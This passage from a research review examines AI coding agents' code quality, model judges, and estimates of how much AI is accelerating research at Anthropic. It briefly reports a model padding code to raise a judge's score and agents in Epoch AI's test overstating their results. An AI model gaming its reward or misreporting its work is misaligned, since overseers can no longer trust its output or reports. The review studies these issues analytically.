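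Merge decisions bear even more directly on the quality gap, but they are a noisy signal. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that only 35.7% of rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent, and 33.1% came with no visible reason. Decisions also depend heavily on the project. *Merged, Not Measured* found that projects which had merged at most 40% of agents' earlier pull requests accepted 33% of new performance fixes, while those that had merged more than 90% accepted 84%. Comparing several attempts at the same change would remove this effect, but a real project normally decides on only one.

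Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained a "critic" model to predict success from about 150,000 pieces of work by OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. They knew whether the change was merged for only 6% of these, and how much of the agent's code survived into the final merged version for 4%. Given one success and one failure, the best critic picked the success 69% of the time when success meant code survival, and 64% when it meant merging. Critics trained only on benchmark results managed 45% and 48%, no better than chance. Whatever these critics had learned about passing tests didn't help them predict which code people kept, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on tests.

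Wang and colleagues then trained a model on equal amounts of work chosen in different ways. Before this training, the model scored 46.6% on SWE-bench Verified. It scored 50.4% after training on code that had fully survived, 47.8% after training on the critic's choices and 46.2% after training on random examples. With the critic's choices, it solved six more of the 500 tasks than before, a difference that could be chance. Again, nobody checked whether reviewers preferred the new code, and survival was measured only up to the merge.

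### Rewards that wait for later changes

A trainer would have to measure whether a change makes later work easier in order to reward maintainability directly. *SWE-CI* (2026) tests agents on a series of changes to the same codebase, so early mistakes affect later rounds. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) gives an agent each later task twice, once starting from its own earlier changes and once from the developers' changes. The difference between the two results measures how much harder the agent's code makes later work than the developers' code does.

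Both are ways to evaluate agents, and no published experiment seems to use such a measurement as a training reward. Cost is one obstacle. Suppose a trainer wants to grade eight attempts at a task by how well five later changes go, and runs each later change four times to reduce the role of luck. That takes 160 extra runs, so the task costs about 21 times as much as with ordinary tests. This is expensive but not absurd for a large company, and the trainer could use the method only for decisions that affect a program's structure.

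### How well models judge code

Model judges can agree with people quite well. Kadam rated 440 pieces of code for readability and maintainability, and a second engineer rated 383 of them without seeing the first ratings. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the two engineers was 0.63. Claude Opus 5.5's agreement was 0.74 with Kadam and 0.70 with the average of the two engineers' ratings. By this measure, the model was about as reliable as another engineer.

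The Qwen Team's web page judge was good at ranking models but poor at judging individual pages. Its ranking of eight models correlated with the human ranking at 0.81 to 0.91, but it matched the human verdict in only 34% to 41% of comparisons between two pages. Ties may explain part of the low agreement. Random errors can cancel out over hundreds of pages, so a judge can be good enough for a leaderboard and still give bad rewards. Training may average out some of those errors too, but it will amplify any that consistently favour the same habit.

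Judges can also miss the same flaws as the model that wrote the code. A model that uses an unsafe file reader because it doesn't detect the danger will probably approve the same reader when reviewing code. Using a different company's model as the judge may help, though models trained on similar code can miss similar flaws.

Training also changes the model being judged, which can make the judge less reliable. One of Wang and colleagues' critics, trained only on outcomes, chose better than chance among Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts but worse than chance among Claude Opus 4.5's. It had apparently learned signs of success specific to one model. Adding a rubric of 24 behaviours, such as misunderstanding the request or skipping tests, made the critic work for both models. The AI judge tested on the Remote Labor Index also became too generous when judging newer models.

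Training also pushes a model towards whatever the judge overrates. When the Qwen Team used judges that saw only source code and screenshots, the model wrote longer and longer code to raise its score. The judge that watched the page in use didn't have this problem. For maintainability, the equivalent would be a judge that tries to change the code instead of just reading it.

### Whether judging is easier than writing

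It is usually easier to check a finished sudoku than to solve one. If the same is true of code, a model could recognise solutions better than its usual ones, train on them, and then repeat the process with higher standards. But the Qwen Team argues that for coding agents, producing a plausible solution has become easier than verifying that it does what people want.

Raghavendra and colleagues' results give some support to the optimistic view. Choosing patches with their rubrics recovered more than half of the difference between a random choice and a perfect one, and better models wrote more useful rubrics. But the judges were stronger than the model that wrote the patches, and the study used hidden tests to measure how well they chose.

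Kadam tested the claim more directly by having models criticise and revise their own code. With the same number of calls to the model, this was no better than generating several solutions and using the tests and analyser to choose one. People rated the self-revised code 0.16 points lower, which is within the margin of error. A separate reviewing role also brought no improvement, scoring 0.04 points lower. These results suggest that a model's own criticism adds little beyond another attempt, but the experiments didn't update the model's weights, so they don't rule out gains from training on its best work.

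Selection is also limited to behavior the model already produces. If a model reuses a project's existing helper function in one attempt out of 16, a good judge can make that habit common. But if the model never does it, the judge has nothing to select, just as Liang and colleagues' student learned nothing from tasks on which every attempt failed. The first example then has to come from a person, a better model or a more varied search. In their survey of self-improving agents, Ren and colleagues trace the need for outside help back to EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that revised its own problem-solving rules but relied on its user to weed out the bad ones.

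The best evidence that models can improve the quality of their own code may come from general progress in models. Kadam compared 13 current models and found that those that solved more contest problems also wrote code with fewer maintainability warnings (a correlation of −0.96) and higher ratings from a model judge (0.90). This supports the expectation that models write better code as their general ability improves, although developers may also have trained the stronger models for code quality.

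The 13 models solved between 10% and 77% of the tasks on DeepSWE, so the correlations mostly show that strong models write better code than weak ones. Models of similar ability can still differ in code quality, as METR's maintainers found with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some qualities also lag far behind correctness. On SusVibes, a benchmark of security in real projects, every frontier model Kadam tested wrote working but insecure code for about four tasks in ten.

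## Whether AI is speeding up the research behind better models

Models tend to write better code as they become generally more capable, so faster AI research could help close the quality gap even if nobody works on code quality directly. AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic. In November 2026 METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. But the estimate has a wide margin of error and rests largely on benchmark scores, and agents still struggle with research that is hard to check quickly. It is much less clear whether the faster research has made AI-written code easier to maintain.

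### Eight times as much code

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few percent before February 2025. A typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Neither figure means that research goes eight times as fast. Claude's share of the code could be high even if nobody saved any time. For example, an engineer could spend an hour directing Claude to write a function and checking the result, when typing it by hand would also have taken an hour. The eightfold rise is in lines of code, and Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Agents may use more lines for the same job, and they make it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered with before. Coding is also only part of a researcher's work.

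Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much research the extra code was worth, using assumptions that some colleagues dispute. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. A standard economic model, the Cobb-Douglas function, combines the two like this:

research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

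With eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

Kwa found that the answer stays close to 2.8 whether extra code is a good or a poor substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, coding would have to become about 23 times as fast for researchers to produce eight times as much code, and they would spend most of their day on other things. If it is a good substitute, they would spend most of the day coding, so a fivefold speedup would be enough.

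Allowing for wordy code lowers the estimate. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although the true figure could be 1.2 to 2.6. If Claude's code is equally wordy, Anthropic's code output rose about 4.4-fold after adjusting for the extra lines, and research output per person rose about twofold. Kwa's central estimate for the effect of coding agents alone is a factor of 2.5.

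Experiments also need computing power. Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. By this formula, making each researcher 2.5 times as productive would make research about 1.7 times as fast with the same chips.

People's own estimates tend to be higher. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) surveyed a wider range of engineers and researchers, whose median estimates were that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 and its speed by three. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew that developers in the 2025 trial had overrated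 AI's help. In May 2026, METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its researchers are writing more code and running more experiments, but it doesn't expect overall progress to rise as quickly.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's November study tried to measure how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an eleven-week investigation inside the company by the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time METR employees. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

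The main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case 1.4 could be the misleading figure.

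A single large jump can also look like faster progress. Suppose the index used to rise 15 points a year and then rises 29 points in one year. Progress may have nearly doubled in speed, or one unusually good model may have added 14 points on top of the old trend. The index would rise another 29 points the next year in the first case, but only 15 in the second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a jump when the company introduced its Mythos models, but that the unreleased models in METR's data make this hard to believe. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) replotted the data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that it also fits a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before.

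METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace about 1.7-fold. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit, along with other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment for the study. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

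In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private central estimate was just below two, though the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

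Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI would have to make researchers much more than twice as fast to double the speed of progress. A model's abilities depend on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently the training uses that power. If computing power is still growing at the same rate, all of the acceleration has to come from better methods.

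Suppose computing and better methods each used to contribute half of the progress. If overall progress doubles from 1 to 2 and computing still contributes 0.5, better methods have to contribute 1.5, three times as much as before. Researchers need both labour and experiments to find those methods. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments doesn't speed up, labour has to become nine times as fast (3²).

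Cotra starts from somewhat different assumptions and puts the range at four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because a faster pace uses up the easy improvements sooner and researchers need more and more help to maintain it. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

Cotra's figure of ten is far above Kwa's 2.5. Kwa's figure is for spring 2026 and counts only AI's help with code, so the true speedup was probably higher than 2.5 by November. An error in METR's estimate leads to a much larger error in Cotra's. If progress had sped up by a factor of 1.3, the bottom of METR's plausible range, the same calculation would give a labour speedup of about 2.6 before the adjustment for harder ideas.

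The result also depends on how much of past progress came from better methods. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in abilities in recent years. If it supplied 80% of past growth instead of half, it would have to become only 2.25 times as fast to double overall progress, and labour would have to become about five times as fast.

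### Research that agents do well

Agents are already very good at improving something they can measure. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so these results don't mean that real training runs become 52 times as fast.

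Anthropic also had agents work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The strong model does worse when it learns from a weak supervisor than from correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of that shortfall in a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-scale models.

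*TasteVal*, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, tests how well a model chooses experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model planned the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent always ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

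This matters because chips are scarce. In the imaginary lab that spent a week thinking about each experiment and a week running it, the same gain would cut the computing to about three days and raise the lab's maximum speedup from 2 to 4.6. But eight tasks is a small sample, and an advantage on them may not carry over to the very large experiments that a company can afford to run only a few times.

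FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, compares agents with published researchers. Its builders took 48 computer science papers, deleted the code for each paper's main contribution from its repository and asked agents to write a better replacement. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 28.

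An agent has five hours, no internet access and one attempt at the hidden tests. It passes only if its code beats the original on every metric and every test case. On one database task, Opus 5.5 had the best overall score but failed because it did worse on two of 24 test articles. The pass rate therefore understates how often an agent's code was better on the whole. On the other hand, the agents may have seen some of the papers during training, and someone had already decided which part of each program was worth replacing.

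### Research that agents do badly

Results are much worse when agents have to find a new idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models, which had already learned about the human method, did better but still didn't match it.

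Agents can also do the engineering for a study without producing research that experts accept. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) reports that agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had first worked on those questions rejected both results. Two cases are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the reviewers knew these questions unusually well.

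*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests a different kind of judgement from the similarly named *TasteVal*. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and picks the better one without trying either. In August 2026 the best model agreed with the experts' choice on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Chance would give 50%, and the standard error is about 5 points, so the model was only slightly better than guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and one below it.

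METR's November update included tasks that rely on judgement. In one, Kinniment and colleagues had models design new tests of AI systems. METR researchers rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Newsroom America reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. Both can be true only if a design can clear METR's bar without being useful to METR, so the ratings are the better guide. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

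### Quick answers and slow ones

| Research task | How the agent can tell whether it is doing well | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training code | Runs the code and times it | About 52-fold, against fourfold for a person in 4–8 hours |
| Choosing experiments (*TasteVal*) | Sees the result of each experiment | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert |
| Replacing code from a paper (FrontierCS 2) | Measures its code in the repository | Better than the original on 28 of 48 tasks |
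| Inventing a training method (Epoch AI) | Runs experiments, but has no hint of what would work | 15% and 2% of the human gain |
| Comparing proposals (*TASTE*) | Gets no feedback before choosing | 60% agreement with experts |
| Designing tests of AI (METR) | Depends on researchers' opinion of the finished design | "Borderline above the bar" |

Agents do best on tasks where they can try something, get a clear result quickly and try again. Reinforcement learning also works best on these tasks, so companies can train models on them heavily. When an agent has only its own judgment to rely on, extra attempts help much less because it can't tell which attempt was good.

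Epoch AI's test doesn't fully fit this explanation, because the agents could measure how well their training methods worked and still failed. They had to choose from a huge number of possible methods, and experiments could show only whether the ones they tried had worked. In FrontierCS 2, by contrast, the original paper had already narrowed the search to one part of one program.

Anthropic has seen a similar difference in everyday research. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, and had models suggest a next step. A Claude judge, given the outcome of each session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. Claude's suggestions could often have saved researchers from a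 mistake, but following them every time would have made many decisions worse.

Figures from OpenAI show that research engineering can be hard for agents too. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models (inference). They completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In September OpenAI had announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its agents fail more than half of those much shorter two-to-four-hour tasks, which suggests that success depends heavily on a task being well defined.

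### How much the slow work matters

Amdahl's law also applies to research as a whole. Let h be the share of the original time taken by work that AI doesn't speed up, and let AI make the rest k times as fast:

speedup = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ k)

| Share AI doesn't speed up | Rest done 10 times as fast | Rest done 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
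| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

When half of the work stays slow, making agents ten times faster again barely speeds up the whole. Reducing the slow share from 50% to 25% roughly doubles the limit on the overall speedup. Progress on judgement could therefore speed up research more than further progress on coding, even if judgement takes far fewer hours.

Anthropic suggests that setting directions is a single-digit percentage of the work. If it is 5%, and AI speeds up only the rest, research can go at most 20 times faster. But the work that AI doesn't speed up also includes reviewing code and waiting for experiments, which could take much more of the time. Coding agents also use chips that can't run experiments at the same time. Udinmwen reports that some of OpenAI's researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for these agents.

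Cotra's tenfold speedup would require that no more than 10% of researchers' own work stay slow. METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training doesn't rule this out, because AI can make people much faster at a job it couldn't do alone. Researchers also told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

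Amdahl's law applies only if people keep doing the same mix of work, and Anthropic's researchers probably don't. Suppose coding used to take half their time and every project still needed the same amount of code and other work. Even instant coding could then only double the number of projects, and so the amount of code, which Kwa points out would make an eightfold rise impossible. Either projects now use much more code, or AI is speeding up the other work as well. If researchers can replace slow work with code, for example by running a dozen simple experiments instead of debating which one to run, the limits in the table are too strict.

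### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI can make research faster without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. Whether the acceleration sustains itself depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Tadepalli's central estimate of r is just above the tipping point of 1, while Wu's calculation puts the feedback below the tipping point.

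A rough calculation shows why the answer is so uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, which is 2.6 doublings. Dividing that by the number of times cumulative research effort doubles in a year gives r. If effort quadruples every year, its cumulative total doubles twice, and r is 1.3. If effort grows tenfold, r is only 0.8. Nobody can measure research effort precisely enough to rule out either value.

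Even an r of 1.3 wouldn't be enough for progress to accelerate if the stock of chips stopped growing. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling the number of AI researchers with the same chips multiplies research effort by 2^0.55, or about 1.5. To make up for this, r would have to exceed 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8. An r of 1.3 would act like 0.7 in the feedback model, so each doubling would take about a third longer than the last.

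Kaplan says that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations and that public estimates of its training compute have usually been too high. If outsiders think a model used twice as much compute as it did, they will estimate only half of its actual gain in efficiency. If this error has grown over time, efficiency has risen faster than outsiders estimate, and r is higher. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If the weight of compute in the formula should be 0.6 instead of 0.45, r would have to exceed 2.5.

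For now, the stock of chips is still growing. Kwa says computing power is tripling every year, which by the same formula would raise research effort about 1.6-fold even if researchers got no faster. So research could keep speeding up for some years even if r is too low for an explosion. If Anthropic's scores keep rising at the doubled rate for another year, that would be some evidence that AI's help is growing, because a fixed amount of help would make that rate hard to sustain as the problems get steadily harder.

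### Whether the code has improved too

METR's twofold estimate covers well-specified tasks that a benchmark can score, and METR is uncertain how these relate to broader real-world ability. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. The study can't show whether faster research leads Anthropic's models to write more maintainable code.

Other evidence from the same period is mixed. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code caught up with their own between late 2025 and June 2026. But in SlopCodeBench, structural erosion rose slightly across three Claude models released after the acceleration began, even though the later models were better at adding features. Three models on 36 problems are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a company's models can get better at passing tests without writing better-structured programs.

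Faster work can also improve existing code. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years, so the company would probably never have done it by hand. If agents make this kind of cleanup practical, a codebase could improve even if new AI-written code is no better designed than before. However, these errors were easy to count, and there is no equally simple way to count the places where a program will be hard to change later.

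METR's maintainer reviews can't show whether faster research is helping to close the quality gap, because the newest model they covered came out just before the acceleration began. Researchers could repeat METR's before-and-after comparison for code quality by having maintainers blindly review patches from every major Claude model since March 2024, all written in the same scaffold. If the maintainers' acceptance rate began to rise faster after October 2025, as the benchmark scores did, faster research would probably be helping to close the gap. If it kept rising at the old rate, Anthropic would have sped up progress mainly on what it can measure.
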